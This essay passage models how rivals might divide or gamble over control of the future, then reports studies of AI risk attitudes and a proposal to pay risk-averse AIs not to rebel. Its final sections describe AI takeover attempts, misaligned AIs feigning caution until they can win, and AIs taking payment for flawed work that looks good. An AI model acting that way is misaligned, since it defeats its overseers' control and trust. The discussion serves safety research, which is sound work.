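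The loser of a draw for the whole future may refuse to accept the result. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that designers build their agents to keep public commitments, and that someone can enforce this if necessary. Without those conditions, the loser has no reason to comply, because complying gives it nothing and fighting still offers the 45% chance it had before. A loser that values resources linearly would stay peaceful in return for 45 units, but giving it that much turns the lottery back into something close to a division. A loser that values resources by their square would need 67 units, and the jealous creed would need everything, so the lottery is hardest to enforce between the rivals who most need it.

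One partial remedy might be to gamble in small steps. Suppose each toss shifts just enough military strength to change the odds of winning a fight by four percentage points. A side that starts even and loses the first toss should comply, because complying leaves it a 46% chance of eventually winning everything, while fighting before it hands anything over gives it 45%. But the steps must shrink as one side weakens, so the process never quite finishes. A side whose creed requires total victory would still need an enforcer for the final stage, and real powers may be unable to measure or transfer strength so precisely.

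### When the rival's share is a harm

So far each side has cared only about what it gets. Many people would also regard some of a rival's projects as evil, and may feel that agreeing to let them happen is worse than fighting to stop them. For linear sides, this feeling doesn't by itself favour either option. If each unit that B controls makes the outcome worse for A by a further amount h, however large, sharing and gambling still tie, because an even split guarantees half the evil and an even gamble has a 50% chance of producing all of it.

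Hatred does weaken the case for avoiding waste. A destroyed galaxy does A no good, but it also spares A the harm B would have done there. If each unit that A controls costs B an amount g, and fighting destroys a fraction k of the prize, the surplus from settling becomes

100k × (1 − gh) / ((1 + g)(1 + h)).

When neither side minds the other's projects, g and h are both zero and the surplus is 100k. It falls to a third of that if both are one half, and to zero if both are 1. If both are above 1, the surplus is negative. Suppose both are 2, the odds are even and a fight carries a 10% chance of extinction. An even split is worth 50 − 100 = −50 to each side. The fight is worth −45, because it might leave the universe empty, which counts as zero. An agreed lottery is also worth −50, so the rule that a lottery beats a destructive fight can fail for sides that would rather see a galaxy empty than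 in a rival's hands.

Such rivals would still do better to leave all the stars alone, which gives each of them 0, than to fight. They might do better still by agreeing to drop only the projects the other side hates most. If they only divide the resources, each side remains free to use its share in the ways the other hates most, so the terms that matter to these rivals are limits on how the resources are used.

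The tie also depends on harm growing in proportion to the rival's share. Suppose the harm is 10 times the square root of the units B controls, so the first units do more harm than later ones. An even split then causes a harm of 71, while an even gamble causes 0 or 100, averaging 50, so A should gamble. The jealous creed is an extreme case, since the first temple does all the harm. If A can tolerate a small enclave but fears a large empire, the harm might instead grow as the square of B's share. If B's total victory still causes a harm of 100, an even split causes only 25, half the gamble's average, so A has a strong reason to share.

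### Threats in a divided world

A rival that survives with resources of its own can also do harm on purpose, to get something in return. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Bob, who cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. An ordinary trade leaves both sides better off by their own standards, but Bob will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

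A total victory leaves the winner with nobody to threaten, but a settlement keeps both sides in existence. This gives a side vulnerable to threats a reason to gamble that ordinary calculations leave out. Suppose A and B split 100 units equally, and B uses 1% of its share, half a unit, to carry out threats. If each unit used this way does as much harm, in A's view, as 100 units do good, A loses 50 and the settlement is worth nothing to it overall. An even chance of winning all 100 units would be worth 50 to A. If a fight would destroy a tenth of the prize, the gamble would be worth 45, and A should still prefer it if B would use more than 0.1% of its share on such threats.

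The danger is greatest for views that give bad things more weight than good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill include views that limit how good the future can be but not how bad, at least when goods and bads are counted separately. The same problem arises if suffering turns out to take fewer resources to produce than anything that would make up for it. If good and bad things carry similar weight, a few threats do little damage. In the example above, A would lose only half a unit.

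Threats can leave their target worse off even if nobody carries them out. If A hands over 20 of its 50 units to protect what it cares about, it has 30 left, again less than the gamble was worth. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that people with the correct moral view would be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples.

Gambling doesn't fully remove the risk of threats, since a side can make them before or during the contest. A side that loses the gamble also can't pay to prevent harms that its rival causes through indifference, which it often could have done with a share of the resources. For people focused on reducing suffering, the choice may therefore depend on whether they expect more suffering from threats or from indifference. There is little evidence on this. Moorhouse and MacAskill have not studied threats in depth, and they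 note that people publish little about them because publicity could make threats more likely.

A ban on threats would remove this reason to gamble, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think prevention is worth trying even if it requires some sacrifice. They are unsure whether all sides would accept a legal system that reliably enforced such a ban. Forethought's proposed nightwatchmen would stop any colony from creating astronomical amounts of suffering, for whatever reason. Forethought expects that, without them, colonies in some of the billions of settled galaxies would eventually do so, and a single winner's colonies could diverge in the same way.

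### People outside the deal

An agreement can be better for everyone who signs it and still be terrible for people who don't. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which has prompted a debate about this, recommends that the US and China hold back superintelligence until 2040. People would then receive claims on space, which they could sell. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept the auction of galaxies out of the main text because it might put off policymakers in Washington.

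*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that the people who were rich when AGI arrived would buy up most of the galaxies for good. Resources would ultimately determine how long people could live, so someone with one galaxy might live only about a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand. Buyer and seller could both prefer each sale, but a commenter on the essay argues that great inequality reinforces itself, because the rich can use their property to obtain laws that take more from everyone else, including people who never sold anything.

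The essay proposes banning the sale of shares or leaving most of space unallocated so that later generations can compete for it on fairer terms. Another commenter points out that people could win those later competitions by making copies of themselves. Despite these objections, the essay ranks the future this plan would produce among the best few per cent of likely outcomes.

In the online discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter objects to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. The people who would live there haven't been born, so they aren't parties to the agreement. A defender replies that the plan forbids slavery and torture, and that the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle over values, with no guarantee that the winner would be any better. The defender adds that religious wars were once common, and that agreeing to live and let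 live has worked better than most other deals. They also expect dogmas to soften over thousands of years. Another participant doubts this because believers could tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful forever.

Whether a settlement is worse than a gamble for people who have no say in it depends on how the shares compare with the odds. Suppose B would keep everyone in its territory in servitude, A would not, and B has a 10% chance of winning. If B gets 10% of the future, the expected number of people in servitude is the same as under the gamble. But in the model with logarithmic utility, returns diminish so steeply that both powers would prefer even an equal split to the gamble, and that would multiply the expected number by five.

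Shares proportional to the odds of winning avoid that result but create another danger. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* acknowledges a warning in the plan's supplement on space that people who expect the future to be divided by bargaining power will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of reducing its risks. Everyone would bear those risks, including people with no prospect of a share.

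Rules about what each side may do with its territory could protect outsiders more directly, if the parties can agree on what the rules mean. But according to the supplement, even a superintelligent AI might need to reflect for some time before it could say exactly what counts as torture or slavery.

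## How people and AI systems value very large stakes

The surplus from settling can range from nothing to nearly the whole future, depending on how the contestants value resources. Nobody has measured how anyone values galaxies, so most of the evidence comes from choices about money, made by people and, more recently, by AI systems. Applying it to a contest for the future means extrapolating far beyond the stakes in those choices.

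### What choices about money reveal

Economists often measure caution by offering people a series of choices between a sure sum and a gamble and noting the sum at which they switch. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, report that people tend to be risk-averse. They cite experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which people playing for real money became more cautious, relative to the amounts at stake, as the stakes rose.

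A person with square-root utility and no other wealth would trade an even chance of winning a prize for a guaranteed quarter of it, whether the prize was $100 or $100 million. If the fraction that people actually accept keeps falling as prizes grow, most would accept a tiny guaranteed share of the future. But that conclusion extrapolates from sums that a laboratory can afford to pay, and Rabin's result shows that people's caution about small bets can be a very poor guide to how they treat large ones. People also take more risks as they get richer, so someone who already owns a galaxy may be less cautious than someone with modest savings.

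How people value money is also an imperfect guide to how they value power or moral aims. People spend most of their money on themselves and their families, and there is a limit to how much food or housing anyone can enjoy. Someone who wants to prevent as much suffering as possible reaches no such limit. The people competing for control of the future will be an unusual group, many of whom will have got there by taking risks that others refused.

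Forethought suggests that people rarely try to take over the world in large part because they are averse to risk in resources. That may be right, but hardly anyone has ever had a realistic chance of succeeding, so even people whose values are linear in resources would seldom have tried.

Forethought estimates that billionaires give away around 6% of their income, and takes this as weak evidence that much greater wealth would not greatly increase the share that people spend on altruistic aims. Billionaires own about $16 trillion in total and give away about $50 billion a year. If their wealth earns 5% a year after inflation, their income is $800 billion.

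The 6% figure can't show whether billionaires' values are linear. A billionaire may keep the other 94% because he has everything he wants, reinvest it to control as much as possible, or save it to give away later. Donations can also have diminishing returns. For example, a donor may want to fund one university building but not a second.

### Wants that run out and wants that don't

Most people have some wants that they can satisfy completely and others that they can't. Forethought argues that as people get richer, each extra dollar buys less comfort, until that dollar does more good when spent on an aim whose returns diminish more slowly. Even people who only weakly want to promote the good could then spend nearly all of a very large fortune on doing so.

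For example, suppose a person's utility is

√x + 0.0005y,

where x is the number of dollars spent on comfort and y the number spent on a linear aim, such as creating happy lives. An extra dollar of comfort adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.0005 when x reaches $1 million. Every dollar after the first million therefore goes to the linear aim. The table shows how two such people, each with no other wealth and an even chance of winning, would value a contest for a prize:

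| Prize | Share the winner would spend on the linear aim | Each person's certainty equivalent | Surplus as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0% | $250,000 | 50% |
| $10 million | 90% | $4.5 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | 99.9% | $499.5 million | 0.1% |

The surplus is $1 million for both of the larger prizes, and would be the same if the prize were a galaxy. Each person will give up at most $500,000 on average to avoid ending up with nothing. They could get the full benefit of an even split by promising the loser $1 million and letting the winner keep the rest. People like this benefit from a guaranteed minimum however large the prize is, but they gain nothing by dividing the rest instead of gambling for it.

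Selfish wants, as well as altruistic ones, can decide how people use vast resources. Forethought's examples include someone who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, and someone who wants ever more shrines to their own image. Wants with increasing returns would eventually outgrow linear ones, so a person with even a slight desire of this kind might come to prefer the gamble once the prize was large enough.

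Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers it plausible that most people today have diminishing returns to resources and care little about very distant galaxies. It says they could come to want more resources if they reflect on their preferences, satisfy their existing wants, or gain technology that lets one person benefit from enormous wealth. Patience could have a similar effect across a whole population. People who care as much about the distant future as about today will tend to save more, so people with their values may come to control a growing share of resources. But Forethought notes that this would take time, and the most important decisions may come first.

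It is less clear that reflection would make values linear. Forethought suspects that many people would reject the conclusions of their more reflective selves, or see those selves as undesirably strange. MacAskill thinks his own values after reflection would probably be cosmic in scale if humans, aliens and AIs tend to converge on the same moral views, and closer to today's common sense if they don't.

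A group whose wants will grow is easier to satisfy early, as in the division that leaves one group with only the Milky Way, but it may give up a great deal by settling then. In the example above, someone negotiating over a future prize of $1 billion would accept just over $250 million if they thought only about comfort, but would demand almost twice as much if they foresaw the linear aim. A rival that already knows its own values are linear therefore has a reason to hurry such a group into signing.

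### Easygoers, bodhisattvas and rivals

Even if some contestants have linear values, most may not. *The value of moral diversity* explores this with a simple model in which powerholders, the people with a say over the future, buy the resources of space at auction after an intelligence explosion.

Most powerholders in the model are "easygoers", who might want the Milky Way full of flourishing humans but don't much mind what happens beyond it. A few are "bodhisattvas", named after the Buddhist figures who devote themselves to helping all beings. They want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing life, which the model treats as the correct moral aim. Rivals also want as many galaxies as they can get, but for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.

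The easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, which leaves the distant ones cheap. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, all equally rich, the bodhisattvas get B/(B + R) of the distant resources. Forethought treats this fraction as the share of the best possible future that people achieve.

Suppose each powerholder has a probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival. With N powerholders, the bodhisattvas' expected share is

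p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one powerholder wants the distant galaxies at all. If 1 in 10,000 people is a bodhisattva, the formula gives these shares:

| Number of powerholders | Rivals are 1 in 100,000 | Rivals are 1 in 10,000 | Rivals are 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 61% | 43% | 9.1% |
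| 1 million | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |

The first row also applies to a winner-take-all contest in which every powerholder is equally likely to win, because the winner would decide alone. Sharing does far better because easygoers leave most of the universe to people who want it.

For a powerholder with linear values, the size of this gain depends on how many others have them too. Let f be the fraction of the N powerholders with linear values. Each of them has a 1/N chance of winning a contest for everything, but can expect about 1/(fN) of the distant galaxies from the auction, so sharing is about 1/f times as good as gambling. If 2 in 10,000 powerholders have linear values, sharing is 5,000 times as good, and if a tenth do, it is ten times as good. If everyone does, the two are equally good. This reason for sharing therefore becomes weaker the more people's wants grow with their wealth.

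Nobody knows the real rates. Forethought estimates the rate of bodhisattvas by multiplying three guesses. Between 0.1% and 50% of people might be committed enough to devote most of their resources to doing good. Of these, 10–50% might reflect in the right way, and 1–100% of those might start from the right intuitions. The product ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. Forethought thinks rivals may be about as common, since they also have to care about distant places and times. If more than a tenth of powerholders were rivals, a few bodhisattvas would add little value.

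From this and other models, Forethought concludes that between 10,000 and 1 million powerholders would be best for reaching a near-best future, but warns that the result is very sensitive to the guesses. The model assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as two randomly chosen people do, though a small group that seized power together would probably be much more alike. Forethought also considers "destroyers", any one of whom would ruin everything. If their rate is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, which Forethought calls a wild guess, more than about 10,000 powerholders would reduce the expected value of the future.

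### How today's AI systems gamble

AI systems may advise, represent, or compete with the people who negotiate over the future. Mikaelson and colleagues tested how cautious such systems are by offering them a choice between a sure number of tokens, a made-up currency, and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. For OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent, or the sure amount a model values as much as the gamble, rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The latter is as close to risk neutrality as the test could measure in one-token steps. The increase is probably because newer models more often calculate the gamble's average payoff, compare it with the sure amount, and choose the larger.

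Larger sums of money produced a different result. Each gamble now paid either half or one and a half times its average, and the averages ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how much of the average each model would give up for certainty:

| Model | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
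| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

Someone with no other wealth would give up 6.7% under square-root utility and 13.4% under logarithmic utility, whatever the stakes. With $10 million at stake, the models therefore chose roughly as if they had one of these utility curves, except Sonnet, which was even more cautious. Two other models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

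Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure why stakes matter to some models. The models' behavior may reflect human habits in their training data, or companies may have trained them to be careful when a decision has serious consequences. Several models were also more cautious when choosing for a person. Kimi K3, for example, valued the token gamble at 9.60 when playing for itself and 7.76 when playing for a human. A government that relied on such a model might get more cautious advice than the government's own values would justify.

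These tests used hypothetical rewards and even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict how it would act as an agent. A model that calculates averages when asked about tokens might still have no lasting wish for resources.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

If a future AI did have such a wish, its attitude to risk could determine whether people could accept a deal with it. The risk-neutral paperclip-maker considered earlier, with its 50% chance of taking over, would demand more than half the universe. Even if people were willing to give up that much, the AI might not believe them, and it could use what it received to seize the rest.

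In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, writing for Forethought, recommend training AI systems towards exponential utility in case attempts to give them good aims fail. Their example is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This utility never rises above 1, however rich the AI becomes, so a 50% chance of controlling the universe is worth at most 0.5.

Suppose people offer the AI x dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will pay. If a failed rebellion or a broken promise leaves it with nothing, it should cooperate when

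0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This requires x to be more than 100 × ln(51), or about $393, so an offer of $394 is enough. More generally, if the AI puts its chance of a successful rebellion at p and its chance of payment at q, the offer must exceed 100 × ln(q/(q − p)) dollars.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance of payment | Offer must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | $69 |
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
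| 50% | 51% | $393 |
| 90% | 99% | $240 |
| 99% | 98% | No offer is enough |

The proposal fails in the last row because the AI thinks rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Even an offer of the whole universe would not change its mind, because it discounts any offer by the chance that people won't pay. In that case, people can help only by becoming more trustworthy or by making rebellion harder.

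Forethought accepts that it might not be possible to make deals with extremely powerful AIs for this reason. It hopes to make deals with weaker ones first. These could include the same AIs at an earlier stage of training, when they would have to worry that an apparent chance to rebel was a test. People could pay them to reveal their real aims or to do research that helps make later systems safe.

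The sums are small enough for companies to build a record of paying them. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to paying about 10 cents a day. Forethought recommends paying much more than the minimum and paying every running copy of an AI separately, in case each copy cares only about its own wealth. An AI 10,000 times less averse to risk would need about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which might still be a bargain for work of superhuman quality.

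Too much caution would cause a different problem. If the choice were between a 99% chance of stealing $10 and a 51% chance of earning $394, the example AI would choose the wage, but a sufficiently risk-averse AI would steal.

### Whether caution learned on small bets lasts

Companies can't offer an AI the universe during training to see what it chooses, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope it will be just as cautious about enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested a simplified version of this problem. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on choices with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes so large that the gap between training and test spanned 98 orders of magnitude. In each test question, one option represented cooperating for a likely but modest payment, and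 another represented rebelling in the hope of a vast one.

| Training method | How often the model cooperated at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Imitating worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions in which the best options tie | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs | 39% |

The effects also appeared in a smaller and a larger Qwen model and in models from Google and Meta. Zhang and colleagues conclude that caution can carry over to astronomical stakes, but not yet consistently enough to rely on. If each choice were independent, a model that cooperates 70% of the time would have a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row. The prizes were imaginary, so the results show how the models answered, not what they would do if they could really seize power.

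Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing a cautious character instead of showing a model how to answer particular gambles. They wrote first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained four newer models to behave as if they were always reading these statements. The two Gemma models learned to cooperate almost as often as copies that could read the statements, while the two Qwen models improved much less.

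Dhoot and colleagues also changed the form of the questions, for example by hiding a decision inside a longer task. The best Qwen models trained with the new method made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of these cases, compared with 46–57% for those trained on worked answers or on pairs of answers. On the Gemma models, these older methods did as well as the new one or better.

In the Gemma models, caution about money carried over strongly to computing time but only weakly to saving lives. An AI could therefore be cautious about its own wealth and still gamble with whatever else it cares about. After training, all four models preferred immediate rewards more strongly than before, which nobody had intended.

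### Objections to the proposal

Critics doubt that this kind of training would work on an AI that was already badly misaligned, because such an AI might pretend to be cautious until it had a real chance to take over. Forethought replies that caution is a simple trait, and that companies might be able to instil it before an AI understands its situation well enough to pretend. Companies can also check exactly whether a choice between gambles fits the intended utility function, whereas they may struggle to check whether millions of lines of code follow their instructions. The training could also succeed without changing an AI's ultimate aim, since an AI that aims to make paperclips is much less dangerous if it values a small wage nearly as much as the universe.

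Another objection is that risk-neutral AIs might be safer than cautious ones in the short run. A risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover that was likely to fail, and its failure would alert everyone to the danger, while a cautious AI would wait until it was strong enough to win. Critics add that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than an AI's paid confession, and that a very cautious AI might refuse to confess. Defenders reply that an early attempt might succeed, and that companies could dismiss a failed one as an isolated malfunction. They also think the safety research that people could buy from cautious AIs would be worth more than the warning. At least one critic agrees that cautious AIs would probably be preferable overall, but expects less from the deals than defenders do.

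If people can't judge an AI's work, such as a plan to make the next AI safe, a misaligned AI could also collect payment for bad work that looks good. Forethought suggests deferring part of the payment until people can evaluate the work. The AI would then earn more if people survived and later approved of its work. This works only if the AI believes that people will still pay after a period of upheaval.

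A cautious AI might even have a reason to seize power, since it would risk being shut down or no longer paid every day, but would face the danger of an escape attempt only once. Defenders answer that an AI with the example utility function cares almost entirely about its next few hundred dollars. If it earned $10 a day, it would have $400 after 40 days, and it would be more likely to lose that money by trying to escape than by waiting.

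Forethought applies similar reasoning to disasters that an AI might want to prevent. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster that a successful rebellion would avert, while payment for cooperating would only let the AI repair some of the damage. If a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and the AI has a 51% chance of being paid for cooperating, rebelling leaves a 10% chance of a disaster with no repairs, and cooperating leaves 9.8%. The AI in this example still cooperates, because it cares far more about making some repairs than about making complete ones.

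The argument changes if the AI expects an all-out war in which the winner takes everything. A small wage would then be nearly worthless to it, but resources that might decide the war would be extremely valuable. Training on small gambles would not have prepared it for such increasing returns. Defenders concede that this AI would care only about winning, but they think the situation is unlikely. They argue that the AI would become cautious again if it saw even a small chance that modest resources could make defeat less terrible.
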